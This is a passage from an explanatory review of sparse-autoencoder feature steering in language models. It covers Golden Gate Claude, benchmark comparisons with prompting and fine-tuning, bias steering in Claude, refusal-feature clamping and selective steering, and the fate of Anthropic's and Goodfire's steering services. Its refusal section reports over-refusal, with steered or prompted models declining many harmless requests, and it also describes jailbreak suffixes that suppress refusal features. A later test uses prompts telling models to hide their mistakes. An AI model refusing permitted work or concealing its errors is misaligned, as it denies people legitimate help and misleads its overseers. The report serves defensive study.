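If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. This is a harsh test for a model like Golden Gate Claude. Willison's pretzel recipe was fluent and full of references to the bridge, but it would have scored zero if a judge had decided it wasn't a recipe for pretzels.

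Louapre tested a range of steering strengths on 50 everyday requests. Below 5, the model didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. Between 5 and 10 it did, but its scores for fluency and for following the request fell abruptly. At higher strengths it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings like "E E E E E". The model splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", so it was probably repeating the first piece of the name. A strength of 8.5 gave the best overall score.

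He then compared this setting on 400 requests with an unsteered Llama instructed by system prompt to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The unsteered model scored 1.67 overall, and the steered model scored 0.44. Steering had roughly halved fluency, from 1.55 to 0.78.

The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept and 1.35 for instructions but only 0.44 overall, because its failures were spread over many replies. A reply without a zero scores at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44% of the replies were acceptable on all three counts.

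Louapre mentions one type of failed output: "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." He wonders whether other features in the model counteract the tower feature when it is too strong.

Clamping the feature at 8.5, instead of adding 8.5 to its existing value, made the tower appear more often without hurting fluency. He also reduced the repetition by making the model's choice of words less random and penalising tokens it had already used. Wu and colleagues had decided against a repetition penalty in their tests because using one often doesn't resemble normal use.

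Steering with more features helped very little. Louapre had found 19 features for the tower across the model's layers, and he tried two and then eight of them, letting an automatic search choose the strengths. Fluency and instruction-following improved, but the tower appeared slightly less often, and the overall score barely rose. The features may be duplicates of each other, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy.

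Louapre's experiment doesn't test Anthropic's suspicion that a single feature needs an extreme setting because related features stay off. He deliberately left out features for Paris and for famous landmarks, which are the kind of related features Anthropic meant.

Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* lets the public chat with the model. As in the 2024 demonstration, steering with one SAE feature can make a chatbot bring up a landmark unprompted and even claim to be it. But this was harder to achieve than it appeared in 2024, and even after all the improvements, Louapre concluded that "prompting is still king".

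### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A test of one landmark in one small model may be unrepresentative. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, had already run the comparison on hundreds of concepts in January 2025, and their result did a lot to lower expectations of SAEs.

They tested two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features. Each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ten ordinary requests. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tried 14 values, used half of the requests to pick the best value for each concept, and scored the method on the other half.

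The competitors differed in what they needed:

- For **prompting**, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which the team placed before the request.
- For **fine-tuning**, the team trained the model on example replies that contained the concept. They tried ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations instead of changing the weights.
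- **Difference-in-means** is the simplest steering vector. It is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- **ReFT-r1**, the team's own method, also produces a single direction, but learns it by training on examples.
- For **SAE steering**, the team added the direction of the feature that the label belonged to.

Averaged over the two layers of each model, the overall scores, out of a possible 2, were:

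| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, clamped | 0.06 | 0.12 |

SAE steering performed worse than even difference-in-means, which only requires averaging and subtracting. The team used 144 examples per concept, which a language model generated for less than a cent.

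Prompting also gained the most from the larger model, while SAE steering by addition hardly changed. Larger models are generally better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions but not to tolerate an added vector. They also concede that the comparison matters for most practical uses.

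The scores for fine-tuning may be too low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.91 on the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.64 in the table. That experiment used the benchmark's judge model and prompts, but it tried several rates for each method and kept the one with the best steering score. Rankings like this one depend partly on how much each method was tuned.

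### Did the benchmark use the wrong features?

A more specific objection to the SAE scores is that Wu and colleagues steered with whichever feature a label came from, even though a feature's label can be a poor guide to the effect of steering with it. The benchmark contains a hint of this problem. When the team used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly, but the steering score stayed about the same (0.157 on average, against 0.165).

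*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes between input features, which respond to something in the text, and output features, which push the model towards particular words. One input feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up an output feature for hair to a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

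Their test for output features needs only one run of the model per feature:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature should promote.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly.
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest as its next word, and note its rank *r* and its probability *p*.

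With *V* as the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, the output score is the amount by which steering raises this quantity:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

An output score near 1 means the feature makes one of its own words almost certain to come next, and a score near 0 means it promotes none of them. In a sample of 100 features from each layer, those with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the model, and few features had both high input and high output scores.

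Arad and colleagues then repeated the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features above a minimum output score:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

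They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with methods that need labelled examples. But the rerun scored much higher even before they removed any features, and at layer 31 this early increase made up about three quarters of the total gain. They suggest that the sample of requests was different or that the judge model is unstable, and neither explanation involves choosing better features. The filter itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31.

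When the filter discards a feature, it also discards that feature's concept, because the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature. The scores for LoRA and prompting still cover all 500 concepts, so the methods are not compared on the same set. The filtered result is useful to someone browsing a dictionary for features that steer well, but less so to someone who wants a particular concept whose feature failed the test.

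The Eiffel Tower feature might well have failed this test, which would have checked whether turning up the feature promotes the tokens its direction most favours. According to the Neuronpedia entry that Louapre reproduces, those tokens include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage". Yet the same feature got Llama to describe itself as a large metal structure, presumably because the later layers do more with a direction from the middle of the model than convert it directly into words.

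Researchers still haven't settled how to choose which features to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, picking the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering.

### Or the wrong labels?

Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, kept Gemma 2 9B and the benchmark's scoring but replaced the labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active in posts with the tag and inactive in other posts. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

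They also clamped the features instead of adding them, and chose each feature's strength using 20 requests, where Wu and colleagues had used five. (They write that the original benchmark used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing one for every concept.)

On several forums, SAE steering now scored around 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. When the researchers tested 100 random features with their usual Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as poor as before. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference. The labels, or the selection of features that came with them, therefore seem to account for more of the improvement than the output score does.

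According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". The results don't quite support that for prompting, which still scored higher. Prompting's scores also rose, probably because a tag like "baseball" is clearer than many automatic labels. The comparison with LoRA is therefore doubtful, because the LoRA scores come from the original concepts and might also have risen with simpler ones.

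Some of the steered replies the researchers print show why a single score can be misleading. With an alcohol feature clamped, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added, "Please drink responsibly." The judge gave this reply 1.5. With an ornithology feature clamped, the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney in which he starts life as a plain, mousey-looking bird and grows up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave it 0 on whether it contained the concept, which made its overall score 0. With a China feature clamped, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which also scored 0 because it ignored the request.

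### Clamping or adding?

The studies contradict each other more directly on how to apply a feature. Wu and colleagues found that clamping scored worse on average than adding (0.088 versus 0.165). Louapre found clamping better, and Jørgensen and Hansen got good results with it.

It's strange that the choice between adding and clamping matters so much, because the two methods are identical wherever the feature is off, which for most features is nearly everywhere. They differ only when the text is already about the concept. If the tower feature is already at 4.77, adding 8.5 raises it above 13, well into the range where Llama broke down, whereas clamping holds it at 8.5. That would suggest clamping should improve fluency, but Louapre observed more mentions of the tower.

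Wu and colleagues noticed that, oddly, very low clamping settings had effects similar to very high ones. Their printed formula may help explain this. It subtracts the encoder's raw output, without the step that sets an inactive feature to zero. If their code did the same, clamping would have added a vector of uncontrolled size even at low settings. The omission may just be simplified notation, and they don't discuss it.

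Clamping improved from 0.06 on the 2B Gemma model to 0.12 on the 9B one. These two results don't establish a trend that would extend to a model of Sonnet's size, because the SAEs differed too. Those for the 2B model had about 16,000 features and came from the version without assistant training, while those for the 9B model had about 131,000 and came from the assistant version.

### What an SAE adds

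The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far SAE steering trails prompting. Its score on Gemma 2 9B rose from below 0.2 to around 0.6 with different concepts, features and requests, which shows that the original benchmark understated its performance. Prompting still scored higher in every study that measured it on the same concepts.

An SAE adds little if the goal is only to make a chatbot talk about a chosen landmark, because a sentence in the system prompt does that better. Someone who wants a steering vector can get one from a few dozen examples without an SAE. In most of these comparisons, a direction trained for steering, like ReFT-r1's, scored as well as or better than SAE features.

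An SAE is more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 both need a concept and examples. An SAE produces thousands or millions of candidate directions from unlabelled text, and people can look through them for things they wouldn't have thought to ask about. They can then steer with a direction to check what it does. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend feature steering for this kind of check but not for products, because they regard it as "*controlled* damage" to the model.

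### What carries over to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic never released its SAEs for Sonnet, so all of these scores come from other models, the largest of which has only 9 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* demonstrates SAE steering on a much larger open model, but it is a company's account of its own product.

Differences other than size could also matter. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with one published set of SAEs, while Louapre had some success on the same model with another. An average over 500 automatically labelled features is also weak evidence about the bridge feature, which Anthropic's researchers hand-picked from a far larger dictionary, and vice versa.

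The low scores also don't prove that Golden Gate Claude would have scored badly. Louapre compared steering with prompting on Llama, but nobody has published the same comparison for Sonnet, which would test the steered model against ordinary Sonnet told to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

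## Does feature steering work as a control for useful ends?

Golden Gate Claude only had to bring up the bridge, and nobody relied on the rest of its answers. A company that steers a model to make it less biased or harder to misuse also needs the model to stay as capable as before. In tests on Claude 3 Sonnet and several open models, steering usually produced a large change in the intended direction, but the side effects varied a lot and were hard to predict.

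### Reducing social bias in Claude

Five months after the demonstration, Anthropic published a study of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ten of them relate to age, gender, disability or discrimination, six to neutrality or balance, five to political ideologies and issues, and three to Asian or American culture. Of the other five, three represent agreement or empathy, one represents refusal, and one represents general safety.

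The main test of bias was BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions, according to *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026). Some of the questions are deliberately ambiguous, like this invented example: "A grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a taxi with an app. Who was bad with phones?" The right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. Other questions do contain the answer, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) explains that the model should then go by the evidence in the text.

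Anthropic reported BBQ scores for nine kinds of bias and added multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Claude's general knowledge held up only at strengths between −5 and 5, so the team looked for useful effects within that range. These are some of the changes they found between the two ends of it:

| Feature | What the team measured | Change from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
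| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | from 25% to near 0% |
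| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | from 32% to 50% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24% |

(Most of these appear to be changes in percentage points, although Anthropic writes them as plain percentages.)

Several features had strong effects on their own topics. Turning up the pro-life feature made Claude choose many more anti-abortion answers, and turning up the left-wing feature made it choose fewer. But the off-target effects were sometimes larger than the intended ones. The gender feature changed age bias more than gender bias, although it isn't necessarily active in text about age. The pro-life feature affected answers about immigration over five times as much as the feature about immigrants did.

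Anthropic suspects that the concepts are correlated inside the model. This is plausible, since Claude learned from what people write, and people who write against abortion may often write against immigration too. If so, a cleaner feature might not solve the problem, because the later layers might still connect the two topics.

The political neutrality result is weak evidence of balance. The team treated an average of 50% as neutral on abortion, but a model that picked answers at random would get the same score.

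The best results came from two other features, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to lower bias in all nine categories, most of all for age, disability and physical appearance. With the multiple perspectives feature set to 5, age bias was 17% lower than without steering and disability bias was 7% lower, but the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Claude answered BBQ questions as accurately as before at that setting, while the neutrality feature slightly reduced its accuracy.

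One possible reason for that drop is that "unknown" is the unbiased answer to every ambiguous question. A feature that makes Claude less likely to take sides would lower its bias score on those questions, but could also make it answer "unknown" when the text does say who was bad with phones. Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

### The nurse sentence

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) returns to the nurse example from the original paper and shows how the answer changes as the steering strength increases. The researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering it with the gender bias awareness feature.

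Without steering, five of Claude's six completions referred to the nurse as a woman and one as a man, so using only "she" at a steering strength of 5 was a small change. The more obvious change was that Claude began commenting on gender in nursing without being asked.

At 12, well outside the safe range, Claude wrote "Hi there" instead of completing the sentence, then went on about how women have long dominated elementary teaching and how "we" are trying to get more men into early education. The nurse disappeared from the answer, much as the pretzels did from Willison's recipe. The topic still fits the feature's label, so someone checking only whether the feature brought up gender in the professions would count this as a success.

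### Was prompting any more precise?

Off-target effects count against steering only if other methods have fewer of them. Durmus and colleagues therefore wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, each telling Claude what views it held, and tested every prompt on both topics:

| Views in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
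| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |
| Strongly for immigration | 39% | 6% |
| Generally for immigration | 30% | 4% |
| Balanced view of immigration | 51% | 24% |
| Cautious about immigration | 52% | 52% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51% | 55% |

Prompting also changed answers on topics it didn't target. Between the lowest and highest results, the abortion prompts moved answers about abortion by 70 points and answers about immigration by 35. The immigration prompts moved answers about immigration by 51 points and answers about abortion by 22. Similarly, the pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers was a bit under half its effect on abortion answers.

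This is a fairly good result for steering, given that prompting clearly beat SAE features in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The effects of prompts weren't fully predictable either, since Claude gave fewer anti-abortion answers when told that it strongly opposed abortion than when told that it generally did. But the prompts describe a person, and people's views on the two subjects tend to go together, so some of the spillover may be Claude portraying that person accurately. That explanation is less convincing for a feature someone chose because it seemed to represent a single issue.

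The comparison covers only two topics, and the researchers consider it preliminary. Anthropic also acknowledges limits in the main study, which tested 29 features out of millions, relied on multiple-choice questions, and estimated each result from only ten sampled answers per question. The team called its findings mixed and concluded that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone planning to deploy a steered model would first need to evaluate it carefully.

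### Making a model refuse more often

Refusing dangerous requests might seem an easier goal, because a developer can look for features that are active during a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature in turn and tested the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. For the main experiments, they kept the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe requests.

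This avoids the problem of misleading labels, since the researchers chose the feature for its effect. It worked, but at a high price:

| | No steering | Safety prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks over several messages | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
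| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a clamp value of 10, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 32 points and refusals of safe ones by 35. Clamping the feature seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, without making it much better at recognizing dangerous requests.

The loss of knowledge is more surprising because refusals don't explain it. O'Brien and colleagues found none in the benchmark answers. The steered model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other. With the feature clamped at 12, its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The SAE itself was not the main cause, because running the model on the SAE's reconstruction without clamping anything lowered its MMLU score by only about two points.

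To find out whether refusal was a special case, the researchers clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead. Clamping it could reduce accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. It also made the model bring up philosophy in unrelated answers, one of which credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from the steering itself rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

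Lower settings hurt performance much less. When the researchers clamped two refusal features to 5, the MMLU score fell by less than five points and the mathematics score didn't fall at all. The clamping also made the model more resistant to attacks that add a string of text, found by automatic search, to get it to begin its answer with agreement. The success rate of such attacks designed against Phi-3 Mini fell from 53.8% to 8.0%. The researchers suspect that the added text works by suppressing refusal features, in which case clamping directly counteracts it.

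The trade-off was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where the choice of strength could make a large difference. Clamping one refusal feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests from 59.8% to 72.8%, lowered MMLU by 2.4 points, and left mathematics performance intact. At 2.5, the mathematics score fell from 78.9% to 60.7%, and at 3 it was 7.1%. MMLU was still 53.1% at 3, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the severe loss of mathematical ability.

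The safety prompt in the table told Phi-3 Mini to behave responsibly and refuse repeated attempts to get around its instructions. It was less effective than clamping against single unsafe requests but more effective against attacks spread over several messages, and it had almost no effect on the model's knowledge or mathematics. However, the prompted model refused 55.2% of the safe requests in XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. With the feature at 10, the model refused 36.4% of them.

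Steering for other purposes can also affect safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that it can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals, depending on the behaviour it targets.

### Looking for features with fewer side effects

Developers could avoid some of this trouble if they knew in advance which features would steer with few side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four open models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B.

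Duan added each feature's direction to the last token of many short Wikipedia passages and measured the feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the feature pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction, or along the same line, across passages. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the scores. A clean feature has high stability and low spread.

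There is a simple reason to expect some of this to be predictable. For a small push of strength α along a direction **d**, the change in a later feature *j* is roughly

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

where **g**ⱼ describes how sensitive that feature is to each number in the residual stream. If **d** overlaps with the sensitivities of many later features, the push will disturb many of them. A feature whose direction is close to many others in the dictionary is therefore a likely troublemaker, and a researcher can find such features without steering at all.

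Predictions from measurements like this were better than simpler ones based on how often or how strongly a feature is active. But the most useful measurement and the benefit both varied by model. When Duan picked features predicted to be clean and tried them on new passages, they were better on both stability and spread in GPT-2 small. They were reliably better only on stability in Pythia and only on spread in Llama. The improvement in Gemma 2 2B was partial.

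A developer would therefore have to find the right predictors again for each model. Duan also used fixed, fairly gentle steering at one token and didn't test whether the models answered questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues' Llama model lost nearly all its mathematical ability between two neighbouring steering strengths, and a formula for gentle steering may not predict such a sudden drop.

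Anthropic had suggested that steering with a larger SAE might have less diffuse side effects. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 SAEs for the same layer of a Gemma model. Two standard measures of SAE quality, the number of features active at once and the reconstruction error, did not reliably predict how well steering traded safety against usefulness. These SAEs were built for different levels of sparsity, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a larger SAE would help.

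### Steering only where it is needed

Another approach is to leave most of the text unsteered. O'Brien and colleagues proposed steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as unsafe. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instead decide at each token whether to steer. They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are much larger than most of the models above.

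They didn't use SAE features. For each trait, such as honesty, they had the model write good and bad answers to 50 training prompts, then trained a simple classifier to tell the activations apart. This gives a direction **v** of length 1 and a threshold *m*. The residual stream **h** at a token has a reading ρ = **h** · **v** along that direction, and readings below *m* count as misaligned. The researchers compared three methods:

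- **Uniform steering** adds the same vector at every token.
- **Steering to a target** moves each token with a reading below *m* to a fixed target value *s*, by adding (*s* − ρ)**v**. This is clamping with a condition attached.
- **Mirror steering** adds 2α(*m* − ρ)**v** to each token below *m*, where α sets the strength. Tokens far below the threshold get a large push, and those just below it get a small one.

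To see the difference, suppose that the threshold is 2, the target is 6, α is 1, and uniform steering adds 4:

| Original reading | After uniform steering | After steering to a target | After mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Uniform steering pushes the third token to 9 although it was fine at 5. The selective methods leave it unchanged.

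For the main tests, a malicious system prompt told the model to conceal its own mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, and the researchers used steering to restore the good behaviour. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama at the settings they chose, alongside its accuracy on MMLU, which was 82.2% without steering:

| | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
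|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | | 81 | |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | | 25 | |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| To a target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Herbster and colleagues claim that selective steering preserves the model's abilities better than uniform steering, and it mostly does. The exception is steering Llama to a target for honesty, which lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, more than uniform steering did. The researchers traced the drop to the honesty threshold. Llama's activations for ordinary neutral text lie around or below it, so the method kept steering the model on exam questions that had nothing to do with honesty. In Qwen, the same method lowered the score by less than one point.

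Mirror steering had the smallest losses on Llama, but it also restored the least honesty and compassion, so some of its advantage may come from having a weaker effect. It also scored lower than uniform steering for honesty on Qwen, 54 to 80, but both selective methods beat uniform steering for compassion on that model.

A third trait, added later as a check, makes a stronger case. Steering Llama away from insults raised its score from about 20 to between 79 and 85 with all three methods. The researchers then compared steered and unsteered answers to general requests, where a win rate of 50% would mean no loss. Uniform steering won only 6% of these comparisons at the strength it needed, while the selective methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. (The two sets of results come from slightly different layers, which makes the comparison less exact.)

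The honesty direction also helped outside the setting it was derived from. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, steering to a target raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, and mirror steering raised it to 75.5%. Uniform steering reached 77.1%, so the main advantage of selective steering is again that it leaves more of the model's other behavior intact.

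In 2024, Anthropic had proposed another way to limit steering, by applying it only to the model's reply and not the user's question. When Herbster and colleagues tried this on Llama, the honesty score under uniform steering fell from 75 to 38, and the selective methods also lost much of their effect. They think steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. That explanation is specific to their setup, and steering only the reply might work better where the prompt isn't the source of the problem.

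Selective steering works best for maintaining a trait the model usually shows, because most tokens need no correction. It would help much less with a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge. Hardly any text is about the bridge, so almost every token in a pretzel recipe would fall below the threshold and be steered anyway.

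## Why did it stay a demonstration?

Anthropic presented Golden Gate Claude as a research demonstration, never promised a product, and took it offline after a day. Two companies later let outside developers steer features. Anthropic offered an experimental service for Claude, and Goodfire, an interpretability startup, built a commercial one for open models. Goodfire has since withdrawn its service, and it is unclear what happened to Anthropic's.

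### Anthropic's Beta Steering API

In mid-2024, Anthropic invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API, an interface that would let their own programs use Claude. In the sign-up form, Anthropic offered testers control over "a subset of Claude's internal features", along with documentation, example code and, if enough people were interested, a Slack channel with its team. It warned that it couldn't accept every applicant.

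The terms barred testers from using the API in production systems or in apps for customers. Testers also had to agree not to use steering to cause harm or get around Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their use, revoke their access for any reason, and change or end the service at any time. It asked testers to give feedback and share what they built. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* reported much the same terms.

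There appears to be no public account of who got access, what they made, or when the service ended. The form doesn't name a model, but if the API ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model whose features Anthropic had just described, it presumably ended by July 2025, when Anthropic retired that model. The ban on production use shows that Anthropic didn't consider steering ready for customers in 2024, but not what the company learned from the trial, or whether the trial got far enough for it to learn anything.

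### Goodfire's attempt to sell steering

Goodfire left a much better record. In September 2024, it released a chat interface that let people steer Meta's Llama 3 8B. Two months later, its chief executive, Eric Ho, made the case for steering to engineers in the company's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He argued that a developer who writes a prompt is trying to activate certain features indirectly, and suggested setting them directly instead.

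Ho gave three examples of how steering could be used. A developer could turn up a conciseness feature by degrees, whereas a prompt either asks for concise answers or doesn't. A company with ten kinds of customer could adjust features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts. A customer service agent could offer bigger discounts when it detected that the customer was angry. Ho called steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning", though he still recommended real fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts.

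The conciseness example is weaker than it sounds, because a prompt can also set the length, at fifty words or two hundred. The discount example is more interesting because the steering depends on what the model detects.

Goodfire launched the full service, Ember, in December 2024 for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, developers could search for features by meaning, compare two sets of examples to find features that differed, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let a tool called Auto Steer choose the features and their strengths. They could also add conditions. In the guide's example, the model becomes funnier whenever it talks like a pirate, and stops writing if the pirate features get too strong.

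In April 2025, Goodfire added a note to its launch post saying that Ember had grown into a general interpretability platform and describing the Llama service as an early application. By February 2026, it had added another note to its older posts, saying "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." To deprecate software is to stop recommending or supporting it, usually before removing it. Goodfire gave no reason in the note.

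Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, came closest to giving a reason that same month in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She said Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". She was explaining how the company picks research problems, not why it had withdrawn the service. But Ho had pitched steering as able to do what those techniques couldn't, and it's hard to keep selling a product that way after reaching Deng's conclusion.

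Goodfire had also found other things to sell. It announced $150 million in new funding that month, and its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* offers selected partners a platform for examining, reshaping and monitoring models. Deng described one system already in production at the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, which uses Goodfire's tools to detect personal information in users' queries by reading the model's activations without changing them.

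Much of Goodfire's research now concerns training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts would teach a model to do both, and Goodfire wants to let developers keep the arithmetic without the pirate talk. A company of a little over 40 people may have dropped its steering service because it had more promising work to do.

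### Prompts and training already did the job

Neither company has fully explained itself. Some of the possible reasons are problems that a company has acknowledged, some are supported by measurements, and some are only inferences.

The best-supported explanation is that steering compares poorly with prompting. Deng acknowledged this problem for Goodfire's own product, and prompting far outscored SAE features on AxBench. A prompt also needs no special access to the model, and anyone on the team can read and change it.

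Deng's colleague Mark Bissell described research in which people at Goodfire and elsewhere found a rough conversion between steering strength and the number of examples in a prompt. From steering experiments, they could predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt would need before the model copied it. If the conversion holds widely, many customers could write a longer prompt instead of steering and get the same effect.

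Ho replied in 2024 that steering should start where prompting fails. Average scores can't rule out cases where prompting fails, but a business needs enough of them. Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, said people associated steering with making a model love the Golden Gate Bridge or talk like Gen Z, and he doubted that it could produce an expert legal reasoner. Deng said Goodfire didn't want steering to be useful only for style, and that legal reasoning would require much more sophisticated interventions.

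### Side effects and settings

Companies have acknowledged off-target effects, and researchers have measured them, including Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, whose steering sometimes changed other biases more than the intended one. Goodfire's own demonstration on Llama 3.3 70B shows why they are awkward for a product. The team asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for pirate speech, and another language model scored each answer for coherence and pirate talk. Goodfire reports the following:

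| Steering strength | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | Full pirate style |
| 0.6 | Most facts right, but not the size of the galaxy |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, some of them converted to nautical units |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong, with a high score from the judge |

This is only one question and one feature, but a customer who relied on that score could have deployed a model that sounded convincing and got its facts wrong. As Goodfire points out, asking the judge to check facts as well would catch this particular failure. However, the customer has to think of each check in advance.

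Each feature also has to be tuned separately. When Goodfire launched Ember, it called finding the right features at the right strength "a challenge" and built Auto Steer to help. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. Turning up one feature was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant turning down several.

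The researchers had a possible explanation for each problem but hadn't tested either one. An SAE at one layer may miss the parts of a concept that later layers add, and later layers may restore a single feature after someone suppresses it.

Tuning alone probably didn't stop steering from becoming a product, because software can do much of the search for good settings. But tuning makes the other problems worse, because each new setting needs its own tests for side effects. Editing a prompt at least rarely turns the output into gibberish.

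### A new dictionary for every model

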